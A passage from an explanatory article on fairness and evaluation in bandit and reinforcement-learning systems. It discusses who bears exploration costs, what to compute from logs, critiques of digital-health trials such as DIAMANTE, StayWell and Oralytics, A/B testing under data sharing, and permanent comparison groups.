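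Other proposals compare individuals instead of groups. In *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025) average the expected outcomes of successive users, giving extra weight to low values. If the first tenth of users have a 10% chance of success and the rest have 60%, the ordinary average is 55%, the geometric mean is 50%, the harmonic mean is 40% and the minimum is 10%. Their algorithm tries all arms equally until one has clearly performed well, then begins to adapt. They warn that very strict versions of this kind of fairness may be unattainable in the short term.

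*Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) proves that part of this loss is unavoidable and grows with the number of arms. Its algorithm improves on equal rotation by trying the arms in random order until it finds a good one, then pairing each further risky trial with a safe use of that arm.

*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) proposes limiting how sharply the allocation can change as people's features change, so that similar people get similar treatment. The paper splits the total loss into the part due to learning and the part due to this rule. The rule would stop a tutoring system from treating students with scores of 49 and 51 very differently, but it doesn't guarantee either student a good outcome.

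All these proposals divide the burden of exploration among people inside the system. Jung, Kannan and Lutz study someone who can watch other people's results before choosing, in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018). In several kinds of problem, that person's total loss stays below a fixed amount no matter how long the learning continues, because the others have done the exploring.

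### Does personalisation solve the problem by itself?

People in a personalised system bear the exploration until it learns what suits them, and how long that takes depends on how often they use it. If one arm works for a person 60% of the time and the other 50%, the system needs about 160 results from that person, split equally between the arms, to pick the right one nine times out of ten. If the rates are 70% and 40%, about 16 are enough. If the person rates only one answer in ten, collecting those results takes about 1,600 and 160 uses respectively.

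According to *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018), either the operator must be able to observe enough about people to group them, or people must stay long enough for the system to learn about them individually. Someone with unusual circumstances who asks an assistant one medical question meets neither condition.

Most systems would therefore combine a person's own results with everybody else's. Suppose A is 10 points better than B for the average person, and this difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. After m uses of each arm, the best estimate for one person gives their own results a weight of about

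m/(m + 49)

and gives the rest to the population average. (The 49 is the variance of a single comparison between the arms, 0.49, divided by the variance between people, 0.01.) With ten uses of each arm, the person's own results count for 17%.

This suits a typical person, who gets A from the start. But for someone who does 10 points better on B, the estimate still favours A, on average, until they have used each arm 49 times. Even then, the system picks the wrong arm half the time. A rule that mostly gives this person A would take even longer, because it would rarely collect results for B.

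Small groups face the same shortage of data. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested bandits that choose among prediction models as the smaller group's share fell from 50% to 1%. Thompson sampling's overall loss generally rose as the share fell. On three datasets, no method had converged after 50,000 rounds when the share was 1%. Those rounds included only about 500 members of the smaller group.

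Language-model systems can make the shortage worse because their features often come from text. The 2025 system mentioned at the start, which learns which language model should answer a question, is a contextual bandit of this kind. A linear formula with d coefficients, fitted to n users on each arm, has a typical prediction error of about σ√(d/n). If σ is 0.5, getting the error down to five percentage points takes about 100 users on each arm per coefficient. A formula with two coefficients therefore needs about 200 users on each arm, and one with 500 needs about 50,000. Numerical summaries of questions often have at least 500 coefficients. Engineers can reduce the number of users needed by shrinking the coefficients towards zero, but then the system treats unusual questions more like ordinary ones. The fair-exploration results above come from proofs, simulations and dosing records, so a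 team building an assistant has to check its own logs.

### What to compute from the logs

Besides the allocation probabilities, the system should record each user's features, the predicted outcome on each arm, the arm assigned and the result. The team should then compute each group's success rate and its exploration rate, which is the share of users who got an arm other than the one that looked best for them at the time. In the 90/10 example, the logs would show roughly the following.

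| | Exploration rate, majority | Exploration rate, minority | Success rate, majority | Success rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 3.8% | 3.8% | 59.5% | 50.5% |
| Separate models | 3.0% | 10.0% | 59.6% | 58.4% |

The team needs each group's success rate on each arm as well as its exploration rate. The pooled model explores on few members of the minority because it wrongly rates A as the best arm for them, so it looks fair if the team checks only exploration rates. The success rates would show that the minority does better on B.

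Groups can have different success rates for reasons unrelated to the allocation, such as one group asking harder questions, so it is fairer to compare each group's result with what the same group would have had under equal allocation or the existing version. Using fixed random allocation for a small share of traffic from every group provides that comparison.

Arrival time needs to be measured both by date and by order within each group. Counting by date shows when each group stops bearing the exploration. With separate models, the majority's test ends after about 600 users have arrived from both groups combined, and the minority's after about 2,000, so only the minority is still being tested during the 1,400 arrivals in between. Counting by order within each group shows how much its early members lost. Here, the minority's first 200 users lost about four percentage points compared with its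 other 800.

Estimates for small groups are imprecise. If 1,000 minority users are split 90:10 between the arms, the typical error in the estimated difference is 5.3 points, so a true difference of 10 points is less than twice the error. Teams should choose the groups before launch. With 20 groups, each tested independently with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be harmed when none is.

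The simulation method by Praharaj and colleagues, described earlier, can also use existing logs to estimate how a different adaptive rule would have performed, provided that every arm was used often enough. A team could fit the simulation to each group separately to estimate, before changing anything, whether a new rule would help the minority and how much worse off it would leave everyone else.

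## Measure whether participants were better off

A scheme can pass every check so far without benefiting the people in it. The decisive test is to randomise people between the adaptive scheme and a non-adaptive one with the same arms, then compare the two groups on the outcome that matters. The adaptive scheme's own records can't replace this comparison, because its success rate may have risen due to drift and its allocation will shift even when the arms are identical.

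Both schemes need the same arms, because otherwise a difference between the groups could come from the arms instead of from adapting.

A single test shows how one run of the scheme turned out. If a bandit pools everyone's results and settles on the wrong arm, all its users are affected, so their outcomes aren't independent. The usual standard errors treat them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. To judge the scheme itself, a team needs several separate runs, such as one in each region, or a system like Google's that runs a separate bandit for each video.

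### DIAMANTE

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial close to this design. The 24-week trial, DIAMANTE, tested text messages that encouraged people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. The control group got one message a week, asking about their mood. The random group also got daily messages about their step count and reasons to walk, with the type chosen at random. For the adaptive group, a contextual bandit using Thompson sampling chose each morning from the same types of message, and chose what time to send them, to try to increase that day's step count.

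The analysis fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps. The last two rows of the table follow from those lines.

| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| Daily steps at the start | 3,197 | 3,698 | 3,480 |
| Gain over 24 weeks | 606 (19%) | 59 (1.6%) | 136 (3.9%) |
| Daily steps at the end | 3,803 | 3,757 | 3,616 |
| Average over the 24 weeks | 3,500 | 3,727 | 3,548 |

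The adaptive group's steps rose significantly faster than those of the other two groups. But it also started lowest and finished only 46 steps a day ahead of the random group. Averaged over the whole trial, the adaptive group walked the least. People's step counts varied so much that chance could easily produce a starting gap of 500 steps, and a group that starts low by chance tends to catch up whatever messages it gets.

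The significance test probably overstates the evidence too. The model lets people start at different levels but assumes everyone in a group changes at the same daily rate. Suppose individual trends varied with a standard deviation of 10 steps a day, or about 1,700 steps over the trial. The typical error in the difference between two groups of 55 would be 1.9 steps a day, and the observed difference of 3.3 between the adaptive and random groups would not be significant.

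The adaptive group also got more messages. It had no feedback message on 6.0% of days, compared with 19.5% in the random group, and no motivational message on 9.3% of days, compared with 24.3%. That comes to about 18% more messages a day. The extra messages resulted from the bandit's selections, so it is fair to count them as part of its effect, but a team could send a message every day without a bandit. A fourth group with the same message frequencies as the adaptive group, but no adapting, would have separated the effect of more messages from the effect of adapting them. The random group got about 11 more messages a week than the control group and its steps rose no faster, which is some evidence against the number of messages as the explanation.

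The team planned for 276 participants and recruited 195, partly because the pandemic prevented recruitment in clinics. They excluded 13 people who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, nine with too little data and five with implausible step counts. If each group began with 65 people, each lost between eight and ten, so the exclusions look fairly even. Missing data were less even, averaging 14 days per person in the adaptive group, 20 in the random group and 26 in the control group. Participants used their own phones and carried them however they liked. A daily message about steps might lead someone to carry the phone more, which would raise the recorded count without any extra walking.

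Results also differed between the two sources of participants in a planned comparison. Among the 63 people from San Francisco's public clinics, the adaptive group improved by 31%, clearly more than the other groups. Among the 105 people who joined online, it improved by 12%, and its trend did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 156 participants, found no significant difference between the groups in how people rated communication with their doctors.

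DIAMANTE's three groups make it a good design to copy. Its results are some evidence that the adaptive messages helped the clinic patients, but weak evidence that the adapting is why they helped.

### What the comparison group receives

The REINFORCE trial tested whether daily messages personalised by reinforcement learning helped people with diabetes take their pills. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, randomised 60 people and measured adherence with electronic pill bottles for six months. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the adaptive messages (95% interval 1.7 to 27.1).

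The comparison group got no motivational messages, so the trial can't separate the benefit of adapting the messages from the benefit of getting a daily text, as Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends heavily on the adjustment. The unadjusted averages were 74.3% and 67.7%, a difference of 6.6 points with a typical error of about 7.8.

Lauffenburger and colleagues also report that message features explained a growing share of the daily variation in adherence, over 40% by the end. This suggests the algorithm's predictions improved, which can happen without anyone taking more pills.

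The study of StayWell, a 60-day programme of mental health tips sent by text, had a proper comparison group and many more participants. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received adaptive tips, people who received random tips and a control group that only answered a daily question about mood. Of the 1,121 adults in the final sample, 949 completed questionnaires at the start and end that measured depression and anxiety, with lower scores being better.

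| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, start and end | 11.52, 8.38 | 10.89, 8.39 | 10.91, 8.25 |
| Anxiety, start and end | 10.56, 7.62 | 9.81, 7.71 | 9.95, 7.77 |

The adaptive group improved most on both scales, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. As in DIAMANTE, the adaptive group started worse and finished level with the others. Comparing gains favours whichever group began with more room to improve, so a trial should compare final outcomes, adjusted for where people started.

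This isn't strong evidence that adapting can't work. The algorithm learned about each person separately and had only 60 days to choose among six kinds of tip and no tip. A random choice would give each option about eight times. The most times anyone got one option was 18 in both the adaptive and random groups, so the algorithm seems to have rarely favoured one option strongly, though it could still have matched tips to particular days. There may also have been little to learn, since *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood*, an analysis of two earlier StayWell trials, found no significant difference in mood between types of message. The trial was also too small to detect the observed gap in depression of 0.64 points between the adaptive and random groups, which would take about 890 people in each.

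Because of a coding error, 97 people in the adaptive group did not receive the intended messages, and the team removed them. Everyone left in that group had answered a question about past treatment, but only 54% of the control group and 38% of the random group had. If the team added that question partway through, the remaining adaptive participants joined later on average than the other groups, and changes over time could explain part of any difference.

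In an earlier StayWell trial, a coding error gave everyone random messages and ruined the planned comparison (Aguilera, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021, *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety*). The protocol, *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19* (Figueroa, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021), had the researchers check the randomisation about every two months, so someone could start and finish the 60-day programme between two checks.

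### Oralytics and its safeguards

The Oralytics team planned for such faults in much more detail. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a toothbrushing app that 79 dental patients in Los Angeles used for 70 days each. The system decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, making 140 decisions per person. Its inputs were the time of day, how well the person had brushed lately, how many prompts they had received and whether they had opened the app the day before.

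Because 140 decisions are few to learn from, the system used one formula for all participants and updated it every Sunday with everyone's results. It was designed to raise a score equal to brushing quality minus a penalty for prompts likely to wear people out.

Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a plausible value x for the advantage of sending a prompt, and sends one if x is above zero. Oralytics put each value through a smooth curve,

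ρ(x) = L + (U − L) / (1 + ce⁻ᵇˣ)ᵏ,

and used the average of ρ as the probability of a prompt. L and U are the clipping limits, and b, c and k set the curve's shape. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8 and c and k equal to 1, for example, a value just above zero counts as slightly more than 0.5 instead of a full vote for the prompt. Small changes in the data then make only small changes in the allocation, so a repeat of the trial would be more likely to treat people similarly.

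Each morning, the system prepared a schedule for the next 70 days. If a phone couldn't fetch the new schedule, it used the last one it had. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it set every probability to 0.5. If a result was missing or malformed, the system stored it but didn't learn from it. The trial used all three fallbacks. The service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using older schedules.

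A fallback to 0.5 suits a choice between a harmless prompt and no prompt, but it would be a poor default where one arm is clearly worse. If a bandit has 90% of users on the better arm, falling back to 0.5 moves 40 of every 100 users to the worse arm. A product should normally fall back to its best-established version.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes automatic alerts. Red alerts covered dangers to participants or the data, such as far too many or too few prompts. Yellow alerts covered faults that stopped the algorithm from learning or personalising. Green issues only needed to be recorded for later analysis. Each day, staff also checked each person's number of prompts against upper and lower limits.

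In one incident, a time-out sent blank schedules to some participants, so they received no prompts. Staff noticed the problem on a dashboard, and engineers fixed it the next business day. The team classed it as green, but it seems to belong under red because missing prompts affect participants directly. Despite the monitoring, an engineering fault also made the data from seven of the 79 people unusable.

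All 79 people had the adaptive scheme, so the trial can't show whether the bandit timed prompts better than a coin toss would have. It can still provide an estimate of whether a prompt improves brushing, because the prompts were partly random.

The second trial won't settle that either. According to BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, all 230 participants will use an electronic toothbrush and an app, but only the intervention group will get personalised coaching, so any benefit could come simply from receiving coaching, as in REINFORCE. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a completion date of September 2027.

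Another recent study makes a comparison closer to the right one but measures a narrower outcome. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli (2026) finds that adaptive timing of oral health prompts improves "coverage" compared with fixed times chosen from users' reports of their habits. Preliminary results from an ongoing randomised trial that uses the method agree. Coverage describes the timing of the prompts, so these results don't show whether people's teeth are healthier.

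*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a cardiac rehabilitation trial intended to enrol 150 patients for about 36 weeks each, with roughly half receiving reinforcement learning. Whether the trial isolates the effect of adapting will depend on what the other half receive.

### Could the personalisation be chance?

An adaptive system produces patterns that look personal even when there is nothing to personalise. Suppose 1,000 users respond equally well to two kinds of message, with a 50% success rate on each, and each user tries both kinds four times. For about 290 of them, one kind will lead by at least two successes by chance. A bandit that learns about each user separately would start sending those users the kind that was ahead, and a chart of its choices would seem to show that it had learned their preferences.

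Trella and colleagues checked for this in Oralytics by resampling, or rerunning the trial in a simulation where the pattern could arise only by chance.

1. They built a model of brushing for each of the 72 people with usable data.
2. They picked a situation, such as an evening after a week of poor brushing, and changed the models so that a prompt made no difference in it.
3. They ran the whole trial 500 times with the original algorithm, recording how much it came to favour prompts in that situation.
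4. They compared those records with what the algorithm had learned in the real trial.

They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three. The algorithm learned that prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app, and chance rarely produced a pattern that strong. It also learned that prompts didn't help in the morning for people who had brushed almost ideally, received more prompts and opened the app. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that prompts helped in the morning for people who had brushed poorly, received more prompts and not opened the app, but the simulations produced the same pattern when prompts had no effect.

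The third case justifies running the check, because the real trial's chart looked convincing on its own. The other two cases need some caution, because about one of the 16 situations would pass a 5% test by chance, and the check is only as reliable as the models of brushing.

Ghosh and colleagues developed this method in their 2024 paper *Did we personalize?* and applied it to a reinforcement-learning version of HeartSteps, the walking study mentioned earlier. They tested whether the algorithm's randomness could explain the differences in how it treated people. A team can run the same check on any system whose allocation rule it can rerun. If randomness is an unlikely explanation, the algorithm probably learned something real, but the team still needs a comparison group to measure how much participants benefited.

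### When two bandits learn from the same data

Companies usually compare two adaptive schemes with an ordinary A/B test. Both halves of the test typically add their results to one shared store, so each scheme learns from the other's users. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) show in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that the test can then favour the wrong scheme.

Suppose two arms succeed 35% and 25% of the time. One scheme picks an arm at random for 10% of its users and gives the rest the current leader. The other is greedy and always uses the leader. In a shared test with 5,000 users each, both schemes use the same results, so they make the same early mistakes. The exploring scheme's random picks also give about 250 people the worse arm, which loses about 25 successes. The greedy scheme uses the results of those picks without making any itself, so it finishes a little over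 20 successes ahead on average.

The company then gives the greedy scheme to all 10,000 users, and exploration stops. If the scheme starts over, tries each arm once and breaks ties at random, it gets permanently stuck on the worse arm at least 37% of the time. It loses more than 360 successes on average. The exploring scheme would have lost about 50 through exploration and perhaps a few dozen more through early mistakes.

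Li and colleagues prove that this reversal holds generally for the greedy rule. When the rule runs alone, its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with either of two standard exploring algorithms, its expected loss stays below a fixed amount, while the exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing. If one scheme is worse because it explores too much, the A/B test still identifies the better scheme, because the worse one still incurs the losses from its own exploration. In simulations of two Thompson samplers whose priors differed in accuracy, the better one also stayed ahead on average, though a single test was more likely to rank them in the wrong order than when the schemes ran separately.

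Keeping each scheme's data separate removes the problem, but each scheme has less data to learn from, and the company has to store and train two systems. Switching everyone back and forth between the schemes avoids that but brings back drift.

Li and colleagues suggest watching the overall success rate as the company gives the apparent winner more users. If the rate falls, the winner may have depended on the other scheme's exploration. Drift could also cause a drop, so a drop is a reason to investigate, or to give the winner different shares of users in similar regions at the same time.

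The same problem affects the basic test that compares adapting with not adapting. If the adaptive scheme learns from a random comparison group, it gets data from exploration it didn't have to do on its own participants. The test then measures how the scheme performs with that extra data, so a company that later ends the comparison group may lose part of the benefit it measured.

### Keep a comparison group

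A permanent system needs a permanent comparison group, because a benefit in the first month may disappear when the users or the product change. If adapting works, the people in that group do worse than they otherwise would. Suppose equal allocation succeeds with 30% of people and the adaptive group is much larger than the comparison group. For 80% power, the comparison group needs roughly the following numbers of people.

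| True benefit of adapting | People in the comparison group | Successes they lose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1,030 | 41 |
| 2 points | 4,100 | 82 |
| 1 point | 16,500 | 165 |

When the benefit of adapting is smaller, each person in the comparison group loses less, but measuring it takes so many more people that their total loss is greater. The team can spread this loss across more people by replacing the group's members every few months. If the scheme learns from each person's own history, members should stay in the group long enough for the adaptive users to have time to benefit.

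Equal allocation is the right comparison only while the team doesn't know which arm is best. Once one arm is clearly ahead, the comparison group should get that arm every time. Its members then lose out only if further adapting helps, and the comparison is more useful because it shows whether to keep the bandit running. Until then, a random group also provides data without the biases of adaptive collection. For example, *Personalizing digital mental health* uses only StayWell's random group to study how each kind of message affects mood.

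Before launch, the team should write down which outcome it will measure and when, how it will adjust for people's starting points, and how large a benefit would justify the scheme. The main analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomised to, even if the software failed them. The team should also state whether the adaptive scheme may learn from the comparison group.

Every day from the first, an automatic check should confirm that both groups are getting the arms their schemes assign. Before looking at outcomes, the team should check that the adaptive allocation has moved away from the random one by more than chance would produce. If it hasn't, the team can't learn much about adapting from the outcomes.

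The stopping rules should return the scheme to the established version when harm passes its limit or when a fault affects more than a stated number of people. They should also end the scheme if, at a planned date, the confidence interval rules out a worthwhile benefit.

The team should report the adaptive and comparison groups' outcomes separately for each kind of user it named before launch. To do this, it has to place a larger share of small groups in the comparison group. A comparison group of 1% of all users would include only about 100 people from a minority of 10,000. Detecting a four-point benefit for that minority takes about 1,150, even if the rest of the minority is on the adaptive scheme. More than a tenth of the minority would therefore go without the adaptive scheme at any one time, compared with about a thousandth of a majority of a million. If that is too many, the team can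 combine results from several periods, as long as it reports how uncertain the minority's result is in the meantime.
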